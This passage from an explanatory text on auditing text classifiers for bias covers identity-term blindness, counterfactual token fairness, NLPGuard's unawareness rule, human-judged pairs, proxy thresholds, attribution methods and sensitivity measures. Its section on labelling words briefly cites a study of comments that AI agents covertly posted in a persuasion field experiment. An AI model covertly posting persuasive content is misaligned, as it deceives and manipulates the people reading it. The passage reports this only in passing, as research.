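- "Captain of the university netball team."

The first four are comments a toxicity filter might have to judge. Of these, only "That's so gay", which uses a group's name as an insult, is arguably toxic. The netball line comes from a résumé.

### Blindness to identity terms

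The narrowest rule forbids only identity terms. Before the classifier receives a text, a program replaces every listed identity term with the token IDENTITY. The classifier's input then shows that the text names a group, but not which one. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) call this blindness and compare it to the common practice of replacing large numbers with a generic NUMBER token.

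Under this rule, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both become "Some people are IDENTITY", so they must get the same score. "That's so gay" becomes "That's so IDENTITY", and the classifier can no longer distinguish the insult from "That's so straight". If "black" is on the list, a program that only matches words will also change "a new black desk" to "a new IDENTITY desk". It won't change the netball line, because "netball" doesn't name a group.

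Garg and colleagues trained toxicity classifiers on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments, with and without this replacement. They had a list of 50 identity terms but replaced only 35 of them, so that they could see what happened to the others. "Christian" was one of the terms they left in place:

| Sentence | Ordinary classifier | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 |
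| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The blind classifier treats the first four groups equally badly. At a threshold of 0.5, which the researchers used elsewhere in the paper, it wrongly flags four of these sentences, while the ordinary classifier wrongly flags one. The IDENTITY token scored 0.54 on its own, presumably because identity terms as a group are common in toxic comments. Five short sentences are a poor sample, though. On real comments that contained identity terms, the methods that narrowed the differences between groups were better than the ordinary classifier at recognising harmless comments but worse at catching toxic ones.

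Blindness also misses references to identity that take more than one word to change. Garg and colleagues give the example of "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". Replacing "Christians" and "Jews" leaves "church" and "temple", which reveal the religion just as well.

### Counterfactual token fairness

An auditor can instead leave the text as it is and test what the classifier does with it. Garg and colleagues call their version of this test counterfactual token fairness. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for a text x, and let Φ(x) be the set of counterfactual texts that a stated list of word swaps produces from x. The classifier passes if

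|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x),

where ε is the largest difference the auditor will accept. If the list contains "gay", "straight" and "Muslim", then "Some people are gay" has two counterfactuals. The ordinary classifier in the table fails on the first of them by 0.96.

The score for "There are many black people!" must be within ε of the score for the same comment about white people, or any other listed group. The desk comment must score about the same as "I bought a new white desk", which is reasonable, but also about the same as "I bought a new Muslim desk", which is nonsense. The netball comment contains no listed term, so it has no counterfactuals, and the classifier passes no matter how it treats netball.

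A blind classifier always passes for the single words it replaces. But a classifier can pass without being blind if the group named makes little difference to its score. The list can also include longer phrases.

Many social scientists doubt that it makes sense to ask how a particular person would have fared if only their race had been different, because race affects so much else in a person's life. Swapping words avoids this problem. Garg and colleagues change what a comment refers to, which is a clearly defined change. But their test, like other word swaps, misses bias related to the comment's author.

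Choosing ε is not straightforward, because the effect of a difference in scores depends on where a website sets its cutoff for removing comments. If it removes comments that score above 0.7, a difference of 0.04 between 0.68 and 0.72 decides whether a comment stays up, while a difference of 0.2 between 0.1 and 0.3 has no effect. The result of an audit also depends on whether the auditor enforces the limit for every swap, as the definition requires, or reports an average, as Garg and colleagues did in their experiments. With 35 terms on the list, a comment that contains one of them has 34 counterfactuals. If 33 of those left the score unchanged and one changed it by 0.68, the average difference would be only 0.02.

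Passing the test doesn't guarantee equal error rates either. Suppose comments about two groups tend to discuss different subjects. A classifier could then ignore the groups' names and still be right about most comments on one group and wrong about most on the other.

Later work has tried more complex counterfactuals. *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (2024) prompts a language model to write counterfactuals with "the same intent and meaning" as the original. In one of the examples given to the model, a threat against "that boy" ends with "let me catch him", and the counterfactual changes "boy" to "girl" and "him" to "her". A single-word swap would have missed the pronoun. Another example changes a "20 year old male" with anorexia to a "20 year old queer", which is less convincing, since many readers would take "queer" to describe sexual orientation and a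 man can be queer. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) adapts the inequality to language models that answer in free text, where the same question can get a different answer each time. It compares two batches of answers, one for each group, and requires the expected difference between them to be at most ε.

### When the group named should change the label

Both rules so far assume that a text deserves the same label whichever group it names. "That's so gay" is a counterexample. People often use "gay" as an insult online but hardly ever use "straight" as one, so a toxicity filter should score "That's so gay" higher than "That's so straight". Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They also arise when a comment repeats a stereotype that makes no sense when applied to another group. Requiring equal scores would mean either missing the insult or flagging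 a harmless remark, and missing the insult would hurt the people the fairness rule was supposed to protect.

The definition can accommodate this if the auditor leaves asymmetric pairs out of Φ(x), but someone has to find those pairs first. For toxicity, Garg and colleagues suggest a shortcut of comparing scores only for comments that human raters labelled harmless. They reason that a harmless comment usually stays harmless whichever group it names, whereas a comment that is toxic only because it attacks one vulnerable group stops being toxic under most swaps. They acknowledge that the shortcut sometimes fails, as when a swap changes "black power" to "white power" in a harmless comment.

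Their error analysis gives some idea of how much asymmetry matters. They trained a classifier to give counterfactuals nearly identical scores and compared its mistakes with those of an ordinary classifier. It missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. It also caught 20 that the ordinary classifier had missed, none of them asymmetric. So asymmetry accounts for about a third of the newly missed comments, and the rest must have had some other cause.

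Exempting asymmetric pairs from the standard also doesn't ensure that a classifier will treat them differently from other pairs. When Garg and colleagues penalised unequal scores only on harmless comments, the classifier learned to treat the identity terms as near-synonyms everywhere, and the average score difference on toxic comments fell from 0.241 to 0.029.

In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025), classifiers trained with counterfactual texts did better on this kind of test for non-toxic texts but worse for toxic ones, so an auditor should report the two separately. The study also used test phrases made of a verb such as "hug" or "destroy" followed by an identity term. The verb determines whether the phrase is toxic, so swapping the identity term should not change the label. These phrases avoid the asymmetry problem, but they are much simpler than most of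 what people write.

### "Unless necessary"

Counterfactual token fairness allows a classifier to penalise identity terms as long as it penalises them all equally. In *NLPGuard*, Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter rule, and they present it explicitly as fairness through unawareness adapted to text. A classifier should not use words associated with protected characteristics in its decisions "unless necessary". (NLPGuard itself is software that looks for such words among those a classifier relies on and changes the training data to reduce that reliance.)

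Treating groups equally is not enough to satisfy fairness through unawareness. One toxicity filter gave "I like this city! There are many black people!" a score of 0.53, and a comment praising a city where nobody judges you for being gay a score of 0.88, because it treated "black" and "gay" as signs of toxicity. The standard would forbid this even if "white" and "straight" raised the score by the same amount.

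The rule depends on two loose terms, "associated" and "necessary". Greco and colleagues define protected characteristics as the nine in Britain's Equality Act 2010, which include age, disability, pregnancy and marriage as well as race, religion and sex. But somebody still has to decide which words are associated with them. Given the same 400 words, two experts on the research team marked 72 and 66 as protected, paid crowdworkers marked 108 and ChatGPT marked 93. An existing dictionary of 51 terms contained only nine of them. A classifier could therefore satisfy the rule as defined by the dictionary while still using dozens of words that the experts, crowdworkers or ChatGPT marked as protected.

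Part of the disagreement is probably about how broadly to read "associated". The crowdworkers had to answer the narrower question of whether a word was "referring to" one of the nine characteristics. ChatGPT marked "headscarf" as a religious word, although it names a piece of clothing. By the same reasoning, "netball" is associated with sex, and so might be "emotional", which pointed to women in the recommendation letters that Alexander and colleagues studied. There is no obvious limit to which words would count.

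Another problem is that a word's meaning can depend on context. "Black" refers to race in the comment about the city and to colour in the comment about the desk, but Greco and colleagues' software labels each word once and applies that label everywhere. They acknowledge this and use a black desk as their example. They also tried giving the language model up to ten sentences containing each word. The resulting labels overlapped with the original ones by 75 per cent, and some sentences led to contradictory labels for the same word.

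"Necessary" is harder to define, and the paper isn't entirely consistent about it. Its introduction says that words such as "gay" and "black" "should not be used in such classifications at all". Later it allows for cases where protected attributes are "necessary for accuracy" or where the task is about them. In those cases, it suggests that the user exempt the relevant category and apply the rule to the rest.

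If "necessary" means "necessary for accuracy", the exception could allow what the rule is meant to forbid, because biased training labels would make a biased shortcut look necessary. It is also unclear how much accuracy is enough. Greco and colleagues' toxicity filter was about as accurate after they removed the protected words from its training data, so by this test almost none of those words were necessary. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a filter handles rare comments such as "That's so gay", in which the identity term is the only sign of toxicity.

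Exempting a whole category is also imprecise. A developer who exempts sexual orientation so that the filter can catch "That's so gay" also allows it to penalise "Some people are gay".

For toxicity detection, it may be better to ask what the label means. One of the six labels in Greco and colleagues' filter was "identity attack". No classifier can recognise an attack on an identity group without using the fact that the text mentions one, so it has to make some use of identity terms. But which group the text mentions usually shouldn't matter. This is an argument for the IDENTITY token, which shows that a group is mentioned without showing which one.

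Hiring is different because the words may describe either the applicant or the applicant's work. Suppose a nurse's résumé includes "ran a clinic for pregnant teenagers". The phrase is associated with pregnancy, age and sex, but it describes the patients, and an employer looking for a midwife needs to know about it. If the same résumé included "currently pregnant", the employer should ignore that. A rule could separate the two phrases by whom they describe, but not by the word "pregnant", which appears in both.

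Accuracy is also a much weaker justification in law than in software. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) cite a ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice that insurers may not use gender to set premiums, even though gender helps predict claims. In general, EU law doesn't let a decision-maker justify direct discrimination by showing that it was useful. An employer there could not defend marking down women as "necessary for accuracy". With a content filter, the developer who chooses the settings normally decides which exceptions are necessary, even though the developer's own work is under scrutiny.

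### Pairs that people say should be treated alike

Another approach is to show people pairs of texts and ask whether treating the two differently would be unfair, as Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) did in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*. They objected that word swaps depend on complete word lists, miss longer changes and sometimes produce absurd phrases, such as "black house" for "white house". Their standard includes a pair only if most people who see it agree that different treatment would be unfair. The classifier must then give both texts the same label.

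They took comments from a public collection of about two million and made a counterfactual version of each in one of three ways. The first was word replacement. The second was style transfer, in which a program deletes the parts of a sentence that indicate one group and a language model fills the gaps with wording about another. In the third, GPT-3, a large language model, rewrote or edited the comment. The main study used 720 pairs, 240 from each method, divided equally among changes between male and female, black and white, and Christian and Muslim, in either direction.

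Nine US workers on Mechanical Turk judged each pair. The question was whether it would be unfair or acceptable for a content moderator to delete one comment but not the other. The workers could answer that both comments ought to be treated the same way, that it would be acceptable to delete only the first, that it would be acceptable to delete only the second, or that either would be fine. The two middle answers give people a way to report an asymmetric counterfactual. The table shows how often they chose the first answer, with the same 720 pairs divided in two ways:

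| Pairs | Share of all answers | Share of pairs with a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 85.9% | 97.5% |
| Style transfer | 85.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT-3 | 83.2% | 93.7% |
| Male and female | 83.5% | 96.6% |
| Black and white | 82.4% | 92.9% |
| Christian and Muslim | 88.4% | 97.9% |

Most people wanted equal treatment for nearly all of the pairs, and simple word replacement did slightly better than the more sophisticated methods. But about one answer in seven went the other way, which the majority vote doesn't show. Dorner and colleagues mention a stricter alternative of requiring equal treatment whenever at least one person asks for it.

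Agreement was lower on a more varied sample of 500 pairs, drawn at random from a larger pool. Five workers each predicted what the average American would say, and a majority favoured equal treatment for 78.8 per cent of the pairs. The larger pool also included changes from one kind of group to another, which may explain some of the difference. One comment asks "you boys" about a fishing trip, and changing "boys" to "Hindus" makes it sound like mockery.

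These figures probably overstate how much the public agrees. After early trials drew bots and careless answers, the researchers admitted only workers who gave the intended answer on nine of ten practice pairs. They chose practice pairs with fairly obvious answers, but the test still selects people who judge easy cases as the researchers do. The workers were not experts in discrimination law, and most were not people the decisions would affect. Dorner and colleagues warn against using the labels directly to judge fairness in high-stakes applications.

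The approach handles "That's so gay" well, because people can say that it deserves different treatment from "That's so straight". Under it, a filter would probably also have to treat a black desk and a white desk alike, but only because any difference would be silly. People are asked about unfairness in general, so their answers can't separate racial bias from mere inconsistency.

The netball line would need a new study in which researchers choose a counterpart, perhaps "Captain of the university rugby team", and ask people about hiring instead of moderation. Judgements don't carry over from one task to another. Dorner and colleagues point out that two biographies that differ only in signs of gender may deserve equal treatment from an employer, but not on a dating site.

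Asking people about every pair is also expensive, so the researchers trained a classifier on about 5,500 labelled pairs to predict the answers. In the main comparison, even the most sensitive version recognised only 47 per cent of the pairs that people thought could be treated differently, so for now a standard of this kind consists mostly of the examples people have judged.

### A limit on what a feature reveals

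None of the rules so far reliably covers a word like "netball", which nobody would put on a list of identity terms. The widest approach measures how strongly a word indicates membership in a protected group, whatever the word means. Weerts and colleagues call this proxy capacity, the extent to which someone could recover a protected attribute from a feature. They distinguish it from proxy use, the extent to which the feature influences a model's predictions, and credit the distinction to the computer scientist Michael Carl Tschantz. For example, a photograph of a face has high proxy capacity for skin colour, but a program that unlocks a phone may not use that information to disadvantage anyone.

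A feature can reveal a protected attribute very clearly for some people and be uninformative for others. Weerts and colleagues show this with US census data on 48,842 people, which include each person's relationship to the head of the household. Of the people listed as "husband", 19,715 were men and one was a woman. Most of the other categories were much less informative about sex. Mutual information, a common measure of association that they describe as running from 0 to 1, was only 0.271 between the whole field and sex. An auditor relying only on that number might therefore allow "husband".

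A second difficulty is deciding how strong the link has to be. British judges require a criterion to "exactly correspond" with the protected characteristic, so everybody it disadvantages must belong to the group. In the leading case, a council offered free swimming to people past the state retirement age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men aged 60 to 64 lost out because of the difference. By this test, "netball" would not count as a stand-in for being a woman, because some men play netball.

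The EU's court has been less strict. It found that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous religious or political symbols could be direct discrimination because some religions require a head covering, even though the ban would also cover large political badges. Fagan (2025) writes in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* that the United States has no clear legal test for regulating proxies. Fagan suggests that when two models are equally accurate, the one with less total proxy power should be preferred, and thinks lawmakers could cap total proxy power over time.

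Sharma (2026) proposes a numerical limit in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, meant to give lenders a consistent way to decide which features are proxies. For each feature, the test finds the value that most strongly indicates membership in a protected group. It flags the feature if the share of people with that value who belong to the group is at least T. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

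The threshold depends on the size of the group. Let π be the group's share of everyone in the data. By Bayes' rule, finding a feature multiplies the odds of group membership, π/(1 − π), by the Bayes factor B, which is how many times more common the feature is inside the group than outside it. The auditor chooses how large B must be before a feature counts as a proxy. Converting the resulting odds back to a probability gives the test:

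flag the feature if P(group | feature) ≥ T, where T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

A fixed threshold such as 95 per cent would demand much more evidence for a small group than for a large one. Sharma's version demands the same evidence for both and lets the threshold move:

| Group's share, π | Evidence needed to reach a fixed 95% | Threshold T if B = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | B = 614 | 0.37 |
| 50% | B = 19 | 0.95 |
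| 80% | B = 4.75 | 0.99 |

Sharma tested the method on tables, so applying it to single words is only an illustration. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 biographies are about Muslims, so π = 0.03. With B = 19, the threshold is 0.57/1.54, or about 37 per cent. If "headscarf" appears in 20 of the 300 biographies and 15 of the other 9,700, then 57 per cent of the biographies containing it are about Muslims, and the test flags the word. If "community" appears in 60 of the 300 and 970 of the others, it is twice as common in the Muslims' biographies, but the test does not flag it because only about 6 per cent of the biographies containing it are about Muslims.

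Vocabulary is a harder case than a lender's table because most words are rare. If 20,000 words unrelated to religion each appeared in five biographies, about 170 of them would by chance have at least two Muslims among their five subjects. That share, 40 per cent or more, is enough to trigger the test. Sharma recommends using confidence intervals to allow for this noise, but an auditor could then conclude little about rare words that do reveal religion.

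The test also examines features one at a time, so it misses weak cues that add up, as Sharma acknowledges. Twelve independent words that are each 1.3 times as common in one group would all pass, but their combined Bayes factor is 1.3¹², or about 23, above the limit of 19. For language models, Sharma suggests estimating P(group | text) from the whole input and altering any text that reveals too much. That would catch combinations, but it might flag nearly every text. The models that Tan and colleagues tested could identify the intended ethnicity and gender from most of the résumés, even without names.

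The auditor must also say whether the standard concerns the author's group or the group of the people described. A test for what words reveal about authors might flag "finna" but pass "black" and "gay". Uses such as "black desk" would further weaken the association between "black" and the author's group, because the test averages over all of a word's meanings.

The formula also requires judgement, because someone has to choose B. Sharma uses B = 19 for illustration and B = 3 in an experiment on census data. For a group that makes up 3 per cent of the data, the threshold is 0.37 with B = 19 and 0.08 with B = 3. Sharma leaves the choice to each organisation and notes that lenders already accept credit scores as legitimate, although the scores differ clearly between demographic groups. In practice, this brings back "unless necessary" in numerical form. The test also requires data on group membership,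 or estimates of it, which a developer doesn't need in order to delete a column.

### What each rule lets through

Each broader rule forbids something that a narrower one permits, but it doesn't always forbid everything the narrower one does. For example, a limit on what words reveal about their writers may let a filter penalise "gay", which blindness prevents.

Under blindness, a classifier can score "Some people are Christian" far below "Some people are gay" if "Christian" is missing from the list of words to replace. Counterfactual token fairness forbids that difference once the auditor includes the swap of "gay" for "Christian".

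Counterfactual token fairness permits a filter to flag every comment that names a group, even harmless ones, because swapping one group's name for another never changes the score. Greco and colleagues' rule forbids the filter from treating the group's name as a sign of toxicity, unless somebody decides that this is necessary.

Under that exception, a developer can exempt sexual orientation and go back to scoring "Some people are gay" above "Some people are straight". A standard based on human judgements would forbid this scoring if most people thought the two comments deserved the same treatment, as they did for nearly all the pairs in Dorner and colleagues' main study.

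Under a standard based on human judgements, an employer's classifier may mark down an applicant for captaining a netball team as long as nobody has written a pair about netball. If half the applicants are women and B is 19, Sharma's test would flag the word "netball" once women made up at least 95 per cent of the applicants who mention it, even if nobody had suspected it.

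## Finding the protected words a classifier relies on

To check whether a classifier follows Greco and colleagues' rule, an auditor has to find out which words affect its output and then decide which of those words are protected. BERT has no fixed weight for each word that the auditor could look up. NLPGuard instead estimates each word's influence from a large collection of texts, in four steps:

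1. Run the classifier on the texts and keep the ones it labels toxic.
2. Score how much each word contributed to the output for each of those texts.
3. Average each word's scores over all its occurrences, and take the 400 words with the highest averages.
4. Decide which of the 400 are protected.

The texts don't need correct labels, because the audit examines how the classifier behaves, not whether it is right. A website could therefore run the audit on its own comments. In the main study, Greco and colleagues ran a BERT-based toxicity filter on 153,164 Wikipedia comments. The filter labelled 36,148 of them toxic, and those went on to the second step.

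### Scoring the words in one text

An attribution method scores how much each word contributed to a classifier's output. Greco and colleagues compared two popular methods, integrated gradients and SHAP.

Integrated gradients starts from a blank version of the text, in which a neutral placeholder stands in for every word, and turns it into the real text in small steps. BERT represents each word as a list of several hundred numbers, so the method can move those numbers gradually from the placeholder's values to the word's. At each step it computes the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if one of the numbers changed slightly. The attribution for input number i is

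IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the toxicity score, x is the real text, x′ is the blank one, and α runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (real). In practice a program replaces the integral with an average over a few dozen steps. Adding up the attributions for a word's numbers gives the word's score, and all the words' scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the real text and the blank one.

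A toy classifier shows why the method needs the intermediate steps. It gives a comment the score σ(6a + 2b − 4), where a is 1 if the comment contains "idiot" and 0 otherwise, b does the same for "gay", and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A comment with neither word scores 0.02, and "My gay neighbour is an idiot" scores 0.98. Because 0.98 is nearly the maximum, the gradients at that point are only 0.11 for "idiot" and 0.04 for "gay", which understates the effect of both words. Integrated gradients also counts the gradients at the intermediate steps, where the score rises steeply. It gives "idiot" 0.72 and "gay" 0.24, which add up to the full difference of 0.96.

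SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, removes whole words instead of fading them in. It compares the output with and without a word, repeats this for different combinations of the other words, and averages the differences. In the toy classifier, adding "gay" raises the score by 0.10 whether or not "idiot" is already there (from 0.02 to 0.12, or from 0.88 to 0.98). SHAP therefore gives "gay" 0.10 and "idiot" 0.86. These add up to 0.96, as they did with integrated gradients, but "gay" gets less than half as much. Neither method is wrong, because there is more than one reasonable way to divide the credit when two words raise a score together.

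SHAP needs only the classifier's outputs, so an outsider can use it on a commercial service, as Hartmann and colleagues did with the five moderation services they audited. The drawback is the number of word combinations, about a million for a text of 20 words. Programs therefore try only a sample. Greco and colleagues, for example, allowed up to 3,000 evaluations per text. Even with sampling, Hartmann and colleagues needed more than a million queries to explain just the services' errors on two datasets.

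On the Wikipedia comments, integrated gradients and SHAP had 307 of their top 400 words in common, or 77 per cent. Integrated gradients took about 0.2 seconds per text and SHAP about 30. For all 36,148 toxic comments, that is roughly two hours for integrated gradients and twelve and a half days for SHAP on a single graphics processor.

Greco and colleagues also deleted the top words from the test comments and measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell. At first, it fell more when they deleted the words that integrated gradients ranked highest, but the difference between the two methods disappeared at about 400 words. The researchers stopped at 400 because deleting more words made less difference, and they used integrated gradients from then on.

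### Labelling the words

The top 400 words include ordinary insults as well as protected words, so someone has to sort them. Greco and colleagues compared several ways of deciding which words refer to one of the nine characteristics in Britain's Equality Act:

| Labeller | Words marked as protected, out of 400 | Agreement with the experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 72 and 66 | 0.81 with each other |
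| GPT-3.5 | 93 | 0.67 and 0.56 |
| Crowdworkers | 108 | 0.48 and 0.44 |
| Fixed dictionary of 51 terms | 9 | Low |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is useful here because most of the words are plainly not protected. Someone who marked no words at all would agree with the first expert on 328 of the 400, or 82 per cent, but get a kappa of 0.

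The kappas and totals imply that the two experts disagreed on about 22 words. GPT-3.5 disagreed with one expert on about 43 words and with the other on about 57. The crowd disagreed with each expert on about 75, so it matched them no more often than someone who marked nothing would have.

How Greco and colleagues counted the crowd's answers may explain part of this. Each word got about five answers and counted as protected if answers naming any of the nine characteristics outnumbered "none of the above" answers, so a word could make the list even if workers disagreed about which characteristic it referred to. The researchers screened out careless workers by checking whether they could tell if words such as "friendly" were toxic, which tests attention but not knowledge of the Equality Act. The experts were members of the research team who had read the Act and agreed on an approach before labelling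 the words separately, so two lawyers who had never met would probably agree less often.

Greco and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 definitions of the nine characteristics. For each word, the model chose one characteristic or "none" and gave a confidence score and a short explanation. Its labels were closer to the experts' than the crowd's were, and it took about a second per word, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study.

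The dictionary came from earlier research on bias in text classifiers. Like any fixed list, it can show only whether a classifier relies on the words its compilers thought of.

All these labellers judged words in isolation, so none could distinguish a black desk from a black neighbour. Newer language models can label phrases in context. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analysed comments that AI agents had covertly posted in a persuasion field experiment, used a prompt that asks for the exact words in a comment that refer to someone's identity. The prompt separates references to the other person's identity from the writer's claims about their own. That distinction would help with a résumé, where "currently pregnant" and "ran a clinic for pregnant teenagers" need different treatment. But the prompt also forbids inferring an identity that the comment doesn't state or clearly imply, so a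 model following it would probably skip "netball".

GPT-3.5 is several generations out of date, and current models would probably handle context better, but they may still be biased. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), language models rated comments as hateful more or less readily depending on the group targeted. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally required stronger language before rating them hateful, while the less capable ones required less. The models tested in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* favoured applicants with minority-associated names when judging who was hireable. Both studies had models judge comments or people rather than label words, so they are only a reason to check a model's labels against a person's.

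### What the count shows

Greco and colleagues repeated the audit on other texts and other classifiers, with GPT-3.5 as the labeller:

| Classifier and texts | Top words examined | Marked as protected |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Wikipedia comments | 400 | 93 |
| Toxicity, company reviews by employees | 400 | 76 |
| Negative sentiment, posts on India's 2019 election | 200 | 16 |
| Positive sentiment, same posts | 200 | 11 |
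| Nurse or not, online biographies | 400 | 43 |
| Journalist or not, online biographies | 400 | 32 |
| Physician or not, online biographies | 400 | 24 |
| Attorney or not, online biographies | 400 | 18 |

The first two rows are for the same classifier, so the count also depends on the texts. People reviewing their employers write about different things from people arguing on Wikipedia, and the list can only include words that appear in the texts. In the nurse classifier, 11 of the 43 protected words were about gender, including "she" and "her". The other three occupation classifiers had two or three gender words each. Auditing the nurse classifier on about 98,000 biographies took 35 minutes.

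Hartmann and colleagues found a higher proportion for Google's moderation service. Of the 50 groups of words that contributed most to its false alarms on one dataset, 26 were identity terms. The two figures aren't comparable, though, because Hartmann and colleagues looked only at harmless texts that the service had flagged, where identity terms are probably unusually common. They also merged similar words such as "woman", "women" and "female" before averaging, while Greco and colleagues counted each word separately.

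The count is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure how much the words affect a comment's score. Two filters could each have 20 protected words in their top 400, even if those words raise a comment's score by an average of 0.5 in one filter, enough to get many harmless comments removed, and by only 0.02 in the other. A word that appears in thousands of comments also adds the same amount to the count as one that appears in three. And because the list always has 400 places, when a developer removes one protected word, another may take its place, even if its effect is much smaller.

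An auditor could reduce these problems by reporting the share of total attribution that goes to protected words, but that figure would depend more heavily on the attribution method. For "My gay neighbour is an idiot", the protected share is 25 per cent with integrated gradients and 10 per cent with SHAP.

Averages are unreliable for rare words. Greco and colleagues divide by the number of occurrences so that rare but important words can appear on the list, but the average for a word that occurs once is a single score. Suppose that 4,000 words have no effect on average, and that their scores in individual texts vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. If each word occurs once, about 90 of them will have an average above 0.2 by chance. If each occurs 100 times, the averages will have a standard deviation of only 0.01, and almost none will exceed 0.2. The top of a ranked list therefore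 tends to contain many rare words that happened to appear in one very toxic comment. Requiring a minimum number of occurrences would help, but it would also exclude rare words that do matter.

The toxicity audit also ranks only the words that push a comment towards "toxic". A filter can use a protected word as a sign that a comment is harmless. Hartmann and colleagues found "Asian", "Latin" and "girl" among the words that contributed most when commercial services let hate speech through. A filter that misses abuse of Asian people because it has learned to associate "Asian" with harmless comments is still using race. Ranking the words that push towards each label, as Greco and colleagues did for sentiment, would catch this.

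A word list will also miss dialect. A classifier might respond strongly to "he be late", but no labeller would mark "he", "be" or "late" as referring to race. An attribution only estimates how a classifier works, so it can be wrong about what the classifier uses.

### Measuring the effect of a swap

An auditor can use word swaps to measure effects directly, without the ranked list. The auditor replaces one group's name with another's and records how much the output changes, as in the counterfactual token fairness test. To summarise many swaps in one number, the auditor has to average either the signed changes or their absolute values.

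The scores that Garg and colleagues reported for their ordinary toxicity classifier show how much this can matter. "Some people are Jewish" scored 0.28, the Christian version 0.04 and the Muslim version 0.46. Starting from the Jewish version, the two swaps change the score by −0.24 and +0.18:

- With signs, the average change is (−0.24 + 0.18)/2 = −0.03.
- Without signs, it is (0.24 + 0.18)/2 = 0.21.

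Either swap changes the score a lot here, but the signed average makes the classifier appear to nearly ignore religion. Signed averages are useful for finding out whether a classifier favours one group over another, and Hartmann and colleagues used them for this. Unawareness forbids a classifier from using the group's name to move the score in either direction, so an auditor checking for it should use the unsigned average.

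Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, define several such summaries. They swapped the names of public figures, which are not protected attributes, but the same formulas work for identity terms. Their toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90, and the same sentence at 0.80 with Katy Perry's name, 0.74 with Taylor Swift's and 0.69 with Rihanna's. These scores have a range of 0.21 and a standard deviation of about 0.08. Averaging either figure over many sentences shows how sensitive the model is to names in general.

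They also measured how often a swap changes the label. The auditor takes all the texts that the model flags before or after the swap and calculates the distance, which is the share flagged only before or only after. If the model flags ten texts before and ten after, with eight in common, four of the twelve texts changed labels, so the distance is 4/12, or 0.33.

Prabhakaran and colleagues ran the test on 4,000 online comments, replacing a pronoun in each with the names of controversial people. The names with the largest effects raised toxicity scores by just over 0.03 on average, but the label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold for calling a comment toxic. The label distance can be much larger than the average score change because it excludes the many comments that the model never flags, and because a small change in score is enough to change the label of a comment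 that is already close to the threshold.

Swapping words can miss some that affect a classifier, because it tests only the words the auditor thinks of swapping. Google's service wrongly flagged many harmless statements about Muslims, but swapping the word "Muslim" changed its scores much less than Hartmann and colleagues expected. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the errors.

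### Replacing the word list with a model

Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, address this by letting a second classifier decide which words count. They train a probe to predict the gender associated with a text, and then measure how far the main classifier depends on the same words as the probe. Their measure is

P = wᵀJv.

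J is a table with a row for each label the classifier can output and a column for each number in the input. Each entry is the size of a gradient, |∂fₖ/∂xᵢ|, which measures how fast the probability of label k changes as input i changes. The weights w set how much each label counts, and Krishna and colleagues weight all labels equally. The weights v measure how much each input reveals about gender. Each set of weights adds up to 1, so P is a weighted average of the gradient sizes.

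The probe method differs from a word list in its choice of v. With a list, v gives equal weight to each gendered word in the text and zero to every other word. With a probe, v is proportional to the probe's gradients, so any word that affects its gender prediction gets some weight.

Suppose each word in "She captained the netball team" is represented by a single number, and the main classifier's average gradient is 0.05 for "she", 0.30 for "netball" and zero for the rest. A list that contains only "she" gives P = 0.05. If the probe instead puts a weight of 0.6 on "she", 0.3 on "netball" and 0.1 on the rest, then P = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.12. P now includes the classifier's use of "netball", even though nobody listed the word. In Krishna and colleagues' data, the probe gave noticeable weight to "social" and "architecture" as well as to "she" and "her".

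They prove that P is zero if changing the protected features never changes the classifier's output, provided that v gives weight only to those features. They call this condition statistical parity, which usually means equal rates of favourable predictions in each group. Their condition is much closer to unawareness, because it concerns what the classifier uses and not how its predictions are distributed.

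To test the measure, they asked US crowdworkers whether predictions looked biased by gender. The workers judged 900 predictions from an occupation classifier trained on De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies, and 900 from a toxicity classifier. The table shows how well several measures correlated with their answers:

| Measure | Occupation | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, all words weighted equally | 0.206 | 0.117 |
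| Gendered word swaps | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| Gradients, weighted by a list of gendered words | 0.340 | 0.227 |
| Gradients, weighted by the probe | 0.397 | 0.358 |
| Gradients, weighted by the probe and the words' embeddings | 0.441 | 0.374 |

The probe did better than either the list or the swaps, especially for toxicity, but all the correlations are modest and the workers agreed only moderately with each other. They saw only the text and the prediction, so they could judge whether the result looked like a stereotype but not how the classifier reached it. A classifier can rely on gender and still produce a result that looks fine. The researchers also used only wrong predictions, to collect more biased ones, so the test gives little evidence of how the measure behaves when a classifier is right.

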